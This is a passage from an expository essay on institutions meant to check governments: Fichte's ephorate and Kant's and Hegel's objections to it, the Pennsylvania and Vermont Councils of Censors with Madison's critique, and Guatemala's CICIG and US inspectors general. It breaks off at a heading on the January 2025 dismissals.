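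Day to day, the ephors watch and gather information. They cannot overturn a decision or settle a lawsuit. Fichte limits clear proof against the government to three cases: it did not carry out the law within the time the constitution allows, it contradicted its own earlier rulings, or it committed an obvious injustice to avoid appearing to contradict itself. Once a case is closed, the government must publish each decision and the reasons for it. These tests are mostly formal, which should keep the ephors out of arguments about whether a policy is wise.

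If they find a violation, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The ephors will probably speak to the officials first and try to persuade them to put the matter right.
2. If that fails, they announce an interdict, a name Fichte borrows from the church's power to suspend services in a disobedient territory. Every official becomes a private person and his orders are void. If he goes on governing, he is a rebel.
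3. The same announcement summons the people. They need not all meet in one place, but large crowds should gather in several, ready to put down any resistance by the government.
4. The ephors bring the charges and the government answers them. Neither side votes, and specially appointed men supervise those who do.
5. The people first declare that the suspension, and so their own meeting, is constitutional. Then they decide between the two sides, and their verdict becomes constitutional law.
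6. The losing side is guilty of high treason. If the government loses, its unjust judgments lapse, and the judges who pronounced them pay the damages.

Fichte would charge ephors with treason even for an honest mistake, because he thinks error in such a matter is as dangerous as malice.

Fichte expects the people's verdict to be nearly unanimous and suggests a threshold of seven-eighths or higher. Dissenters may accept the result or emigrate. He is confident of near-unanimity because the people are deciding whether the government's conduct shall be a rule for everyone from now on. If they excuse a government that let a crime go unpunished, they make that crime lawful for any citizen. But this works only if the facts are beyond doubt, which Fichte tells the ephors to ensure, and if voters think of their verdict as a general rule. Voters who like their ruler may well forgive him one robbery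 without thinking that they have made robbery lawful for everyone.

### If the ephors side with the government

Fichte calls collusion between the ephors and the government the last and greatest obstacle to a just state. His main safeguard is a limited term, after which ephors must account for what happened while they held office. If an injustice is still going on, their successors must suspend the government and have the people judge both the government and the retired ephors. Ephors could therefore collude safely only if they were sure that their successors were corruptible too.

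The effect of this threat on an ephor depends on whether he expects his successors to act. Suppose he cares only about his own safety. Let p be the chance that the people would convict the government, and s the chance that his successors would raise the matter if he kept quiet. Declaring an interdict ruins him with probability 1 − p, and silence ruins him with probability s × p. He should act only if p is greater than 1/(1 + s). If his successors are certain to speak, a better than even chance of conviction is enough. If the chance that they will speak is only one in four, the chance of conviction must be above 80%. His successors face the same choice, which depends on what they expect of the ephors after them, so if nobody expects ephors to act, each has little reason to do so.

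Arrese Igor (2019) argues in *Morality and State in the Fichtean Political Philosophy* that Fichte has to assume the ephors are virtuous, although he wanted a theory of right that did not depend on morality. The calculation partly supports this. Fear can take the place of virtue in an ephorate with a reputation for acting, but somebody has to take an unselfish risk to establish that reputation.

Fichte says that a people corrupt enough to fill the ephorate with colluders deserves no better, but he considers two ways it could respond. The people may rise as a whole, which is always lawful because they are the source of all power and cannot rebel against themselves. Or a few private citizens may call on the people to rise. These citizens are presumed rebels, and the government will treat them as such if it can catch them. If the people answer the call and endorse the charges, the callers have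 spoken for the common will. If the people reject the charges or stay at home, the callers are punished for rebellion. They may be martyrs in conscience, but Fichte says they are punished with perfect external justice and ought to have known the people better.

### Kant's argument

Kant wrote *Theory and Practice* (1793) before Fichte's book existed, and was responding to other writers, including Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook he used for his own lectures. Achenwall thought a people may take up arms once a ruler's injustices become more dangerous than a revolt. Kant denied that this was ever permissible. He added that if the Swiss, Dutch and British revolutions had failed, readers of their history would think their celebrated founders deserved execution as criminals.

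Arntzen points out in *Kant on Duty to Oneself and Resistance to Political Authority* that this denial rests on concepts, such as a supreme power and a right, not on the harm that revolts do. One can set out the argument in seven steps.

1. People can have secure rights only where a public power enforces the law and nobody may resist it by force.
2. To have a legal right against someone is to be entitled to coerce him. A legal right of resistance would therefore entitle somebody to coerce the head of state.
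3. If the people and the head of state disagree about whether he has broken the constitution, neither may judge its own cause.
4. The constitution would therefore have to create another public power to judge him and, if necessary, to coerce him.
5. A state has a single highest authority, and whoever can coerce the head of state is the real head of state.
6. The new power must therefore either replace the old head of state, in which case nobody can coerce *it*, or stand beside him as a second head, in which case a third must decide between them.
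7. A constitution therefore cannot contain a lawful power to resist the highest authority.

This is close to Hobbes's regress, but Kant did not accept Hobbes's view that a ruler can do his subjects no wrong. He thought the people had rights against the ruler that they could never give up, even though they could not enforce them. They could complain in public, which he called "freedom of the pen". Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797) repeats the argument in terms of strength: whoever is to limit the supreme power needs at least as much power as it has, and would then be supreme himself.

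Kant thought British history supported his view. The British boasted of the settlement of 1688, yet their constitution had no provision for what the people could do if a king broke it. When the leaders of the revolution removed James II, they claimed that he had abdicated, because a right to depose him would have made the constitution contradict itself. But the example can also count against Kant. The British had no lawful procedure for removing a king, so they removed one without it and then had to pretend they hadn't. Fichte's constitution was meant to prevent this sort of embarrassment.

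Kant's argument also has an internal difficulty. He forbids anyone to judge his own cause, yet says that the ruler, who controls enforcement, must decide between himself and an oppressed people. He needs the impartiality rule to defeat the people's claim, but does not apply it to the ruler's claim, which it would also defeat. Some of his contemporaries doubted that his conclusion followed from his principles. Beck, in *Kant and the Right of Revolution*, thinks that Kant could easily have asserted a right to resist a tyrannical government, and notes that August Wilhelm Rehberg, one of Kant's disciples, derived such a right from Kantian premises in the next issue of the same journal.

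### Does a state need a single highest authority?

The argument depends mostly on step 5. If "highest authority" means someone whom nobody may coerce, then two people who can coerce each other are both something less. It follows only that the state has no highest authority in that sense, which is not a contradiction. Kant would reply that the state's disputes could then never end. But, as with Hobbes's regress, different bodies can make the final decision on different questions.

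Under Fichte's constitution, the government makes the final decision on every lawsuit and every matter of policy. The ephors decide whether the people must meet, and the people, once they have met, decide whether the government broke the law. No two of them make the final decision on the same question, so nobody needs a third head of state to choose between them. The interdict suspends the officials but leaves the constitution in force, so it is not the kind of overthrow Kant thought no constitution could authorise.

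Kant allowed something similar on a smaller scale. The *Doctrine of Right* lets a parliament refuse a government's demands, which he calls negative resistance. It also lets the sovereign lawmaker remove the ruler who executes the laws, though not punish him. But no one may coerce the sovereign. Fichte blurred the distinction between sovereign and ruler by letting his government make laws as well as execute them.

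Städtler (2017) reads the ephorate as a state limiting its own power through its constitution, and says that Kant and Hegel judged resistance by an older concept of sovereignty. This seems right but incomplete, because Fichte kept the idea of a supreme power. He gave it to the assembled people, whom he calls responsible only to God, though they seldom assemble. Damiani, in *Political Authority and Popular Sovereignty in the young Fichte*, makes the related point that the design lets the people exercise their sovereignty directly while representatives still govern.

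Kant also thought that an assembled people displaces its ruler. *Kant and the French Revolution* describes how he distinguished a lawful transition in France from the popular rebellion that came later. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant explains that Louis XVI lost his sovereignty by leaving the state's debts to the people's representatives. He and Fichte therefore disagree mainly about who may call the people together, and less about what the people may do once they have lawfully met. Kant thought only the ruler could do so and that if anyone else tried, the people could act only as factions, while Fichte thought a rule written in advance could turn a faction into a people.

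Step 5 still causes trouble between the announcement and the vote. The ephors say the government has lost its authority, the government says the ephors are abusing theirs, and the only body that could settle the dispute has not yet met.

### Hegel's objection

Hegel focuses on this gap in *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law* (1802–03). Fichte's state coerces individuals into obeying the general will, so something must also coerce the people at the top. Hegel first supposes that government and governed coerce each other. If one side is stronger, it coerces the other and nothing coerces it. If they are equally strong, they cancel each other out and the state stops. Arranging the parts in a circle, so that each pushes the next and the last pushes the first, does not help, because a machine designed this way to run forever would never start.

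Hegel thinks that Fichte tried to escape the problem by giving the government all the actual power and the ephors only a possible one. But then the government can stop the ephors from supervising it, or prevent or ignore the announcement. It can also claim to be in the right, because the ephors are private persons with private wills, just as the ministers are, and the government is as well placed to accuse the ephors of deserting the general will as they are to accuse the government. Hegel mentions a recent government, probably Bonaparte's in 1799, that dissolved a legislature obstructing it. One of the men involved remarked that a supervisory council would have met with the same violence if it had resisted. Even if the government allowed the people to meet, Hegel thought they would be only a mob, busy with private affairs and untrained in public ones.

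The charge of deadlock is a weak objection to Fichte, because he wants the state to stop for as long as the people need to decide. The charge that a weaker body cannot stop a stronger one is more serious. Fichte says the interdict will enforce itself, because a citizen who loses a case will refuse to obey a void judgment and one who wins cannot rely on it. But a litigant who thinks the government will survive has good reason to obey, so he will ignore the judgment only if he thinks the people will uphold the interdict.

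Hegel treats force as a fixed quantity that each side holds. But a government's force consists mostly of soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, who can change their minds about whom to obey. An official announcement that their superiors are now private persons might change many minds, particularly if each man hears that his colleagues have heard it too. So a body with no soldiers may win if enough people expect it to, though nobody can guarantee that expectation by drafting a constitution. Fichte did add one safeguard, that a government must never be strong enough to resist the people as a whole. The crowds of Zaragoza lost that advantage over their king once he brought in an army from outside.

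### Why Fichte gave it up

Fichte returned to the subject in his lectures of 1812, published as *Rechtslehre*. The manuscript is fragmentary and in places little more than notes. Richard Schottky, who introduced a modern edition, describes it as a new presentation of the earlier theory that more openly emphasizes the citizen's subjection to the state. Fichte still thought that the principles behind the ephorate were correct and that officials should be responsible to every citizen. But he had decided, for several reasons, that nobody could put the institution into practice.

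Nobody would stop the ephors from starting a revolution against a government that had broken no law. The government, which held all the power, would not leave them alone either. The Roman patricians had killed tribunes, and a government that killed its ephors would afterwards find enough false charges to justify itself. Fichte had also lost confidence in the people as the final judge. Their verdict is formally law because no higher court exists, but this does not make it just, and he now asked whether a few of the wisest citizens deserved more trust than a majority gathered "God only knows how".

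Fichte's original scheme already had a penalty for reckless ephors and a rule against violence towards them, and he says he had foreseen the problem of a corrupt people. But he had come to doubt that people were good enough to make the rules work. This concedes a great deal, since he had meant the ephorate to work among people who could not trust one another.

Fichte kept the idea of an informal ephorate. Wherever people learn to think for themselves, he said, a power grows up that watches the government and warns it, and governments that allow free speech usually listen. If they do not, the same power may eventually call the people together. This had happened in France, with bad results that he thought inevitable until morals improved. His position was now close to Kant's freedom of the pen, though he still expected a government that ignored the warnings to face a revolt. A government could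 not arrest everyone in the informal ephorate at once, but the ephorate has no procedure, and nobody in it has a duty to speak.

### A power only to stop

Officials who can only stop things have less power to abuse than officials who can give orders. An ephor cannot levy a tax, appoint a relative or imprison an enemy, so someone who captured him would gain much less than by capturing a syndic. He could still sell his silence or threaten an interdict to extract favours, and the private talks that Fichte expects beforehand would give him a convenient opportunity. The danger of a treason charge should limit this, because a government that knows it is innocent can refuse his demands and leave him to justify any interdict to the people.

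The greater drawback is that stopping a state itself does harm. Fichte's government must protect everyone's property and support anyone who cannot live by his work, and during an interdict no court, constable or relief officer has authority to do either. He calls this the greatest misfortune that could happen to a people, yet sets no date by which the people must reach a verdict. When the government's offence is neglect, suspending it produces more neglect until the verdict. A power to stop the government is safe only if people can wait without serious harm, which depends on what has stopped and for how long.

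A power to suspend a single decision would disrupt far less, and cautious ephors would be more willing to use it. Fichte rejected it because the ephors would then be judges and the government would no longer be supreme. He didn't need to insist so strictly on a single highest authority. If different bodies can have the final say on different questions, an ephor could have it on whether one judgment must wait for review without becoming the ruler of the state. Fichte's all-or-nothing power keeps the theory simple but makes the ephors reluctant to use it.

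Without an assembly, the interdict is little more than a strong public statement. Officials would go back to work, and the ephors would be at the mercy of the men they had accused. The government cannot lawfully cancel the interdict, but its effect depends on outside backing. The ephors can encourage that backing by telling all citizens on the same day that they may disobey, which a citizen acting alone could do only as a rebel. Fear of this may keep a government honest without any meeting, and Fichte says that such arrangements exist so that nobody will ever have to use them. But the fear lasts only while officials believe that the people would come, and after a long quiet period neither side has much evidence about that.

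Fichte had no working example, though Pennsylvania had tried a council that could call a convention. His American translator, A. E. Kroeger, later thought he had found one, and in a footnote to Fichte's text he calls events in Missouri between 1861 and 1864 an exact analogy. A state convention there declared the offices of a secessionist governor and his legislature vacant and set up its own government. But the convention was made up of elected delegates rather than the people themselves, and federal troops had driven the governor out of the capital before the delegates removed him.

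## Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, 1776 to 1790

Pennsylvania wrote an elected overseer into its constitution in 1776, twenty years before Fichte published his plan for ephors. The constitution gave most power to a single-house Assembly, which could remove judges. There was no governor, only an executive council without a veto. The main legal check was a Council of Censors, which was to meet every seven years and examine whether the rest of the government had kept to the constitution. It met once, in 1783 and 1784. James Madison used its record in *The Federalist 50* (1788) to argue that such bodies do not work, but Vermont copied the council and kept its version until 1870.

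### What section 47 allowed

The council took its name from the censors of ancient Rome, who supervised public customs and could expel senators. Meader, in *The Council of Censors* (1899), reports that the idea was credited to James Cannon, a mathematics teacher, and George Bryan, a politician who later sat on the council himself. Under section 47 of the constitution, the voters of Philadelphia and of each county, whatever its size, would elect two censors in October 1783 and every seven years after that. The censors' powers lasted one year from the election.

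They had to find out whether the Assembly and the executive had taken powers that the constitution did not give them, whether taxes were fair, where the public money had gone, and whether officials had carried out the laws. They could:

- send for people, papers and records;
- censure officials publicly;
- order impeachments;
- recommend that the Assembly repeal laws that broke the constitution;
- call a convention to amend the constitution, if two-thirds of all the elected censors agreed that this was absolutely necessary.

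On the scale of powers set out earlier, the first four amount to little more than access and publication. New (2019), in *Referendum on the Revolution*, writes that the council could strike down laws, but section 47 let it only recommend repeal. Its power to order impeachments depended on the cooperation of the two bodies under review, because the Assembly brought impeachments and the executive council tried them. Section 47 set no penalty for ignoring a censure.

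The power to call a convention was more substantial. The Assembly could neither amend the constitution nor propose amendments (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2023). Only the censors could start a change, and the Assembly had no lawful way to take that power from them. But the power only allowed them to seek changes to the constitution's text, not to act directly against an official who had violated it.

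### Two parties on one council

Pennsylvanians had quarrelled about the constitution since 1776. The Constitutionalists defended it as government by the people. The Republicans, unrelated to the later party of that name, wanted a second chamber, a governor with a veto, and judges who held office during good behaviour. Both parties won seats on the council, so its members had already taken opposing sides on the constitution they were reviewing.

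The council appointed a committee on violations in November 1783, but the Republicans, who had a small majority, were more interested in rewriting the constitution. The Council of Censors' minutes show that on 2 January 1784 they passed a resolution that some articles "absolutely require alteration and amendment". They then adopted a set of amendments, including one that would have abolished the council. Because voters had elected 26 censors, calling a convention required 18 votes, and the Republicans had 12.

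Nine Constitutionalists signed a protest saying that the vote had settled the matter against a convention, and that without the council the people's only remedy for abuses would be to take up arms. The Republicans answered in a public address that the minority represented less than a third of the people. A small county had as many censors as a large one, and a third of the censors could block any change. The council then adjourned until June so that voters could pressure the minority.

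The adjournment helped the Constitutionalists. Samuel Miles, a Republican censor for Philadelphia, resigned, and the city's voters replaced him with Bryan. This change, along with other absences and arrivals, gave the Constitutionalists a majority by August. They also had a petition from 18,000 citizens against changing the constitution, according to Meader.

| Date in 1784 | Question | For | Against |
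|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Some articles absolutely require amendment | 12 | 10 |
| 21 January | The vote of 2 January did not decide whether to call a convention | 13 | 9 |
| 21 January | Publish the Republicans' address | 12 | 10 |
| 16 September | There is no absolute necessity for a convention | 14 | 8 |
| 24 September | Approve the final address to the people | 12 | 9 |

Meader found only one vote in all the proceedings in which a censor opposed his party, and that vote did not concern the constitution.

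### What the censors found and what the Assembly did

The council did not take up its committee's report on violations until 16 August, two months before its powers ran out. Madison summarised the findings in *The Federalist* 48. The Assembly had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read, a requirement that was one of the constitution's main safeguards against bad legislation. It had also violated the right to trial by jury, taken over executive powers, changed judges' salaries, which were supposed to be fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts. The executive had often broken the constitution too, though wartime necessity caused many of its breaches.

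The parties disagreed less about these facts than about their meaning. As New describes it, the Republicans said that the Assembly had reduced the executive and the supreme court to phantoms, which proved that the constitution was defective. The Constitutionalists admitted that the Assembly had sometimes broken the rules, but saw these as isolated abuses that did not require changing the constitution. An Assembly that wanted to ignore the findings could therefore point out that the censors disagreed about what should follow from them.

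Levy (1986), in *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, concludes that the council was so divided that it did nothing. This is slightly too harsh, since the council published a detailed account of the government's misconduct, but there is little evidence that anyone behaved differently as a result. Madison had never heard of the council's decisions changing how the Assembly acted, and he believed that the Assembly had once rejected the council's reading of the constitution and won, though he does not say when. He was also campaigning for a federal constitution without such a council, so he had a reason to play down what the censors had achieved. Still, Meader's much longer account mentions no law that the Assembly repealed on the censors' advice.

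The Assembly's most serious act of defiance came five years later. In March 1789 it voted 41 to 17 to ask the people whether they wanted a convention, and in September it voted 39 to 17 to call one. Sixteen members, including the former censor James McLene, signed a protest against the first vote, arguing that any change should come through the censors. The majority said that the people could alter their government whenever they liked, and that the council was unequal, expensive and too slow. According to the Pennsylvania State Archives' catalogue entry on POWER Library, the Assembly "ignored" the constitution's procedure for revision. The new constitution of 1790 had a second chamber and a governor, but no Council of Censors.

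So the censors lost the one power that the Assembly could not lawfully take from them. No censors were in office in 1789 to defend it, because the previous censors' authority had expired in October 1784 and voters were not due to elect new ones until 1790. The protesters in the Assembly could only record their dissent.

### Madison's argument

*The Federalist* was a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the U.S. Constitution. In numbers 48 to 51, Madison asks how to keep each branch of government within its limits. He first argues that written limits are not enough, citing the censors' findings as evidence. He considers the legislature the branch to fear most in a republic. Its powers are broad and hard to define, and other officials tend to become dependent on it because it controls taxation and can influence their pay.

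Federalist Number 49 considers Thomas Jefferson's proposal that any two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote, could call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. Madison replies that two branches might combine against the third, and that frequent appeals to the people would weaken respect for the government. His main objection is that the legislature would usually win. Its members are numerous and well known in their districts, so voters would probably send many of them to the convention, where they would judge their own conduct. Fichte later proposed a similar appeal to the people but included no safeguard against this problem.

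Number 50 discusses reviews at fixed intervals. If the interval is short, the reviewers will still be caught up in the disputes they must judge, and if it is long, the prospect of censure will be too distant to restrain anyone. Madison doubts that an assembly of one or two hundred members, eager for some favourite measure, would stop because it might be condemned in ten, fifteen or twenty years. By then the abuse may have done its harm, or have lasted so long that it is hard to remove.

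Madison noted that the leading censors had also led the parties, and that several had held office during the seven years under review. Two had been vice-presidents of the executive council, others had sat on it, and the modern editors of the essay count fourteen former members of the Assembly. Some were judging measures they had supported or opposed. Madison observed that the censors split into the same two groups on every question, however unrelated. He took this as proof that passion had decided their votes, because people who reason freely about separate questions will divide differently from one to the next.

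Madison did not think that banning former officials would solve this. The parties would choose other people, probably less able ones, who owed their seats to the same leaders. He also thought no one could expect parties to disappear, since that would happen only in a public emergency or if liberty were lost.

Madison relies on the censors' findings to show that the Assembly had abused its power, but he also says that party passion governed the censors' decisions and that they may have misread the constitution. The findings are probably sound in outline, because Constitutionalists admitted violations that hurt their own case. This suggests that a partisan council can establish facts fairly well, even if it cannot agree on a remedy.

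Madison gave his own remedy in *Federalist No. 51*, an essay that Alexander Hamilton also claimed. Since outside checks had proved inadequate, he proposed to arrange the government so that its parts would keep one another in place. Each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have a personal motive to use them, so that officials protecting their own authority would also defend the constitution's limits. For this to work, the branches should have as little say as possible in appointing one another's members and should not control one another's pay. Madison would also weaken the legislature by splitting it into two houses and strengthen the executive with a veto.

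Pennsylvania's judges held seven-year commissions, but the Assembly could remove them at any time for misbehaviour. The Republican censors pointed out in the minutes that if judges dared to disobey an unconstitutional law, the Assembly that had passed it could dismiss them at once. Under Madison's scheme, a judge who could not be dismissed in this way would decide whether the law was constitutional when the first case arose, years before any censors met.

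### Vermont's council

Vermont also had a council of censors, although Madison wrote that one state had tried the experiment. Vermont was then governing itself outside the Union, and had copied Pennsylvania's constitution in 1777 with some changes. Its voters elected thirteen censors statewide, and no sitting member of the legislature or the executive could serve. The first council proposed amendments in 1785–86, and a convention adopted some of them in 1786, including one that let the governor and his council delay a bill until the next session. According to *The Amendment Process*, a history by the Vermont State Archives and Records Administration (VSARA), no state had previously amended its constitution by a method set out in the constitution itself.

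Later councils had mixed results. They proposed a senate five times. Conventions rejected it by 188 votes to 20 in 1814 and by 182 to 47 in 1828, then accepted it by 116 to 113 in 1836. A fixed timetable had some value here, because each new council could raise a reform that the last convention had refused. Other successful amendments let voters elect sheriffs and various local judges.

The conventions also checked the censors. Each town sent one delegate regardless of its population, so the conventions usually rejected plans to apportion seats by population. The council of 1855–56 tried to avoid this by calling a convention with delegates apportioned by population. The delegates met in 1857, declared that the censors had acted unwisely, and adjourned without considering the amendments.

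The censors had less success in holding officials to the law. In 1799 they ordered the legislature to impeach William Coley, a sheriff who they believed had overcharged for summoning jurors. A legislative committee decided that he could have charged about a dollar more than he did, and the legislature dismissed the case. Three days later another committee reported that the law allowed payment only for miles actually travelled, which supported the censors' view. The censors published the contradiction, but Coley went unpunished. They also asked more than once for the repeal of laws supporting the church with taxes. The legislature repealed them in 1807, though dissenting churches had also campaigned for this.

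Samuel Williams, a historian of Vermont whom Meader quotes, complained in 1806 that the legislature often paid "but little regard" to the censors' decisions, and the people still less. In 1869 Joseph Colburn, himself a censor, said that an earlier council's censure of laws passed during the War of 1812 had come too late and undone nothing, and that voters had already dealt with the problem by not re-electing the legislators responsible. The council of 1869 proposed its own abolition, and a convention accepted the proposal the following year by 123 votes to 85.

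### How much more power would have helped

Vermont's censors had the same powers as Pennsylvania's and met just as rarely, yet they obtained amendments where Pennsylvania's did not even obtain a convention. Party division explains much of the difference. Vermont elected its censors statewide, which usually gave the strongest party control of the whole council. The censors could therefore reach two-thirds, and the town delegates then provided the opposition. Pennsylvania's method of election put both parties on the council in nearly equal numbers, so neither could reach the required majority.

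Party division does not explain why officials in both states paid so little attention to censures. Even when Vermont's censors agreed, the legislature could dismiss an impeachment they had ordered. The censors' lack of sanctions mattered, and so did the timing of their reviews. A power to suspend laws would have been of limited use to censors who first read a law six years after the Assembly passed it, when people had already paid taxes or lost lawsuits under it.

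Giving more power to a council that met every seven years might also have made Pennsylvania's politics worse. A few changes of membership between January and August 1784 reversed the majority. If the censors could have annulled laws, control of those few seats would have determined which laws survived, and each party would have had even more reason to fill them with loyal members. A veto would have helped Pennsylvania only if the censors sat continuously and did not owe their seats to the parties in the Assembly, and Section 47 provided for neither.

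Madison's remedy deals with the timing, since a governor or a second chamber can object before a bill becomes law. It deals less well with parties, because an official has a motive to resist another branch that threatens his own power, but much less of one when his political allies control that branch and are doing what he wants. Madison had noticed something like this in Pennsylvania, writing in *The Federalist* 48 that most of the executive's breaches not explained by the war had followed the Assembly's known wishes.

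## Watchdogs dismissed by governments: Guatemala's anti-impunity commission and US inspectors general

Guatemala and the United States have both removed watchdogs in the middle of their work. President Jimmy Morales of Guatemala ended the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG, its Spanish initials) after it began investigating him. President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, who look for fraud and waste inside US federal agencies, on one day in January 2025. CICIG could help put a suspect in prison, while an inspector general can do little more than investigate and report, but both depended on the government they were investigating.

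### A commission that could not prosecute alone

Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, but wartime networks of soldiers, police and officials survived and moved into organised crime. The government asked the United Nations for help. A first plan would have let foreign investigators prosecute on their own, but Guatemala's Constitutional Court advised in 2004 that only the country's public prosecutor may do that. Guatemala and the United Nations (2006) eventually signed a compromise agreement, which took effect in September 2007.

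Under the agreement, CICIG could demand documents and statements from any state official, who had to comply without delay. Subject to the constitution, its staff could enter any government building, barracks or prison without notice. It could publish reports, recommend new laws, and report officials who obstructed it so that their superiors could discipline them. It could also file criminal complaints and join a prosecution as a *querellante adhesivo*, a private party who works alongside the state prosecutor and can offer evidence. But it could not charge or arrest anyone, so it needed the public prosecutor to assign special prosecutors and the police to provide special units.

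While the agreement lasted, a Guatemalan president who disliked an investigation could not lawfully dismiss CICIG's commissioner or cut his budget. The UN Secretary-General appointed the commissioner, who had diplomatic immunity. Foreign governments funded the work through voluntary contributions, and Guatemala supplied only the offices.

The agreement's weakness was that it ran for two years and could continue only if both sides consented in writing. According to Surf Wiki, the first renewal, in 2009, was an exchange of letters in which Guatemala's foreign minister asked for two more years and the Secretary-General agreed three weeks later. In twelve years CICIG needed five renewals, each from a government that it might be investigating. The agreement named no court or arbitrator, so the two sides could resolve disputes about its meaning only by negotiating.

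### The case against President Pérez Molina

CICIG depended heavily on having a willing public prosecutor, as its early years showed. Its first commissioner, the Spanish judge and prosecutor Carlos Castresana, resigned in June 2010 in protest at a new attorney general, whom he accused of links to organised crime. The Constitutional Court annulled the appointment within days. The next two attorneys general, Claudia Paz y Paz and Thelma Aldana, worked closely with CICIG, and its best-known cases date from their terms.

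The largest was a customs fraud called La Línea, after the telephone line that importers rang to arrange it. They bribed a network of officials in return for paying less duty. CICIG and the public prosecutor built the case on tens of thousands of intercepted calls, and on 16 April 2015 they announced the first arrests. They named the vice-president's private secretary as a leader of the scheme. Large crowds began to gather in the capital every week, and the vice-president, Roxana Baldetti, resigned in May. In August the investigators said that President Otto Pérez Molina was also involved. Congress voted 132 to 0 on 1 September to remove his immunity, and within two days he had resigned and was in custody. In December 2022 a court sentenced him and Baldetti to 16 years in prison.

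CICIG's mandate was due to expire that September, and Pérez Molina had been reluctant to extend it. A week after the first arrests, he asked the UN for another two years. He could legally have let the commission lapse, but with his vice-president's secretary accused and foreign donors pressing him, doing so would have looked like an attempt to stop the case. Outside backing thus protected CICIG from a lapse that its agreement allowed.

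By its own count when it closed, CICIG had helped bring more than 120 cases against over 1,500 people and win more than 400 convictions. These figures show its reach better than its effect on crime, because we cannot tell from them how many of the cases Guatemala's prosecutors would have brought without it. But it is hard to believe that the prosecutors would have jailed a sitting president's whole circle on their own, and no inspector general has ever done anything comparable.

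### How Morales ended it

Morales, a former television comedian, won the election that followed with the slogan "neither corrupt nor a thief". He first supported CICIG and asked for its mandate to run until September 2019. Then it investigated his brother and son over false invoices (a court later acquitted both) and his party over hidden campaign money. On 25 August 2017, CICIG and Aldana asked for his immunity to be lifted. Two days later he declared the commissioner, the Colombian former judge Iván Velásquez, unwelcome and ordered him to leave the country.

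The Constitutional Court blocked the expulsion, and Velásquez stayed. But Congress kept Morales's immunity. By then CICIG had also investigated many members of Congress, who had more to fear from it than their predecessors did when voting against Pérez Molina.

Morales tried again a year later, and the court answered him each time:

| Date | What the government did | What the Constitutional Court ordered | What happened |
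|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Ordered Velásquez to leave | Suspended the order | He stayed |
| August 2018 | Announced that it would not renew the mandate | Nothing that could compel a renewal | The mandate ran out a year later |
| September 2018 | Barred Velásquez from returning after a trip abroad | Told the government to let the commissioner in | The government kept him out, and he worked from abroad |
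| January 2019 | Declared the agreement over and gave CICIG's staff 24 hours to leave | Suspended the termination | Foreign staff left for their own safety, and CICIG continued with reduced work |

In September 2018 the government argued that the court's order to admit the commissioner did not name Velásquez, so the UN should send somebody else. The border officials obeyed the president. In January 2019 they held one of CICIG's investigators at the airport for about a day, until the courts obtained his release. The judges had no officers of their own, so enforcement depended on the officials whose conduct they were trying to change.

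Morales's attempt to end the agreement early had little support in its text, which allowed the UN to withdraw, for example if Guatemala failed to cooperate, but gave Guatemala no such right. The UN rejected the termination, and the court suspended it. This gave CICIG at most eight more months of work, because Morales could obey every ruling and still let the agreement expire in September 2019. Renewal required Guatemala's written consent, which the court could not give on his behalf.

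Morales also faced less pressure than Pérez Molina had. The United States, an important donor, had pressed for the renewal of CICIG's mandate in 2015 but responded mildly when Morales refused to renew it. He announced his refusal in front of rows of military and police officers, while army vehicles drove past CICIG's offices.

The agreement also obliged the government to protect everyone who cooperated with CICIG, even after it closed, but this did little to protect the Guatemalans involved. In July 2021 Consuelo Porras, the attorney general whom Morales had appointed, dismissed Juan Francisco Sandoval, the head of the special prosecutor's office that had worked with CICIG. He fled the country that night, and other prosecutors and judges followed him into exile. Unlike the foreign staff, who had immunity for what they had done on duty, their local colleagues depended entirely on the state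 for protection.

### Who CICIG answered to

Morales and his supporters complained that CICIG answered to no one. It was unelected but investigated elected politicians, and no Guatemalan institution could dismiss the commissioner or take him to court. Critics also objected that suspects in its cases spent years in jail awaiting trial. In Washington, some members of Congress took up the case of the Bitkovs, a Russian family who had bought false identity papers in Guatemala and received long prison sentences. These members suspected that CICIG had acted in the interest of a Russian state bank, which CICIG denied. In 2018, Senator Marco Rubio held up $6 million of CICIG's American funding over the case.

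CICIG's defenders replied that it could not convict anybody. A Guatemalan prosecutor had to bring each case, and a Guatemalan judge had to decide it under Guatemalan law. The commissioner also had to report periodically to the Secretary-General, who could authorise the removal of his immunity. This reply answers the complaint fairly well for the court cases, because a defendant could challenge CICIG's evidence like any other.

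It is less convincing about the commissioner's own conduct. The agreement created CICIG as a body outside the UN, so the UN's internal discipline did not automatically apply to it. The agreement set out no procedure for complaints against the commissioner or for removing him, and he alone decided whether to lift his staff's immunity. Donors could stop paying, as Rubio's action showed, but they would mainly do so for their own reasons, and a Guatemalan with a grievance could not make them act.

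The two-year term partly filled this gap by letting Guatemala regularly decide whether the commission was still worth having. This was a reasonable way to check the commission, but it left the decision to the executive branch, which allowed a suspect to close the investigation. Giving the decision to Congress might not have helped, since so many of its members were also suspects. A longer fixed term, or a rule barring anyone under investigation from taking part in the decision, might have worked better.

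### What inspectors general can do

The US Congress created the modern inspectors general in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. An inspector general works inside the department he or she oversees. At the large departments, the president appoints the inspector general and the Senate must confirm the choice. Under the law, the choice should be based on integrity and ability, without regard to party. Congress funds their work.

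Inspectors general have a right to their agency's records and can issue subpoenas for documents held by outsiders, such as contractors. They audit programmes, investigate fraud, and must tell the attorney general if they find evidence of a federal crime. They report to the head of the agency and to Congress, normally twice a year. They can report especially serious findings to the agency's head, who has seven days to pass them on to Congress. In most agencies the head cannot stop an audit.

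But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the agency may decline. They do not prosecute, and the law bars them from running the programmes they audit. On the scale of powers set out earlier, they have access and publication, and Congress is their outside backing. A congressional committee can choose to question the agency's head in public or cut the agency's budget.

US inspectors general have less job security than their reputation for independence suggests. The president can remove one without showing wrongdoing, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons for the removal. Congress can object during that time but has no power to stop the removal. In 2022, after Trump had removed several inspectors general in his first term, Congress tightened the rule to require detailed reasons specific to the case. One of those he removed had alerted Congress to the complaint that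 led to his first impeachment.

### The dismissals of January 2025

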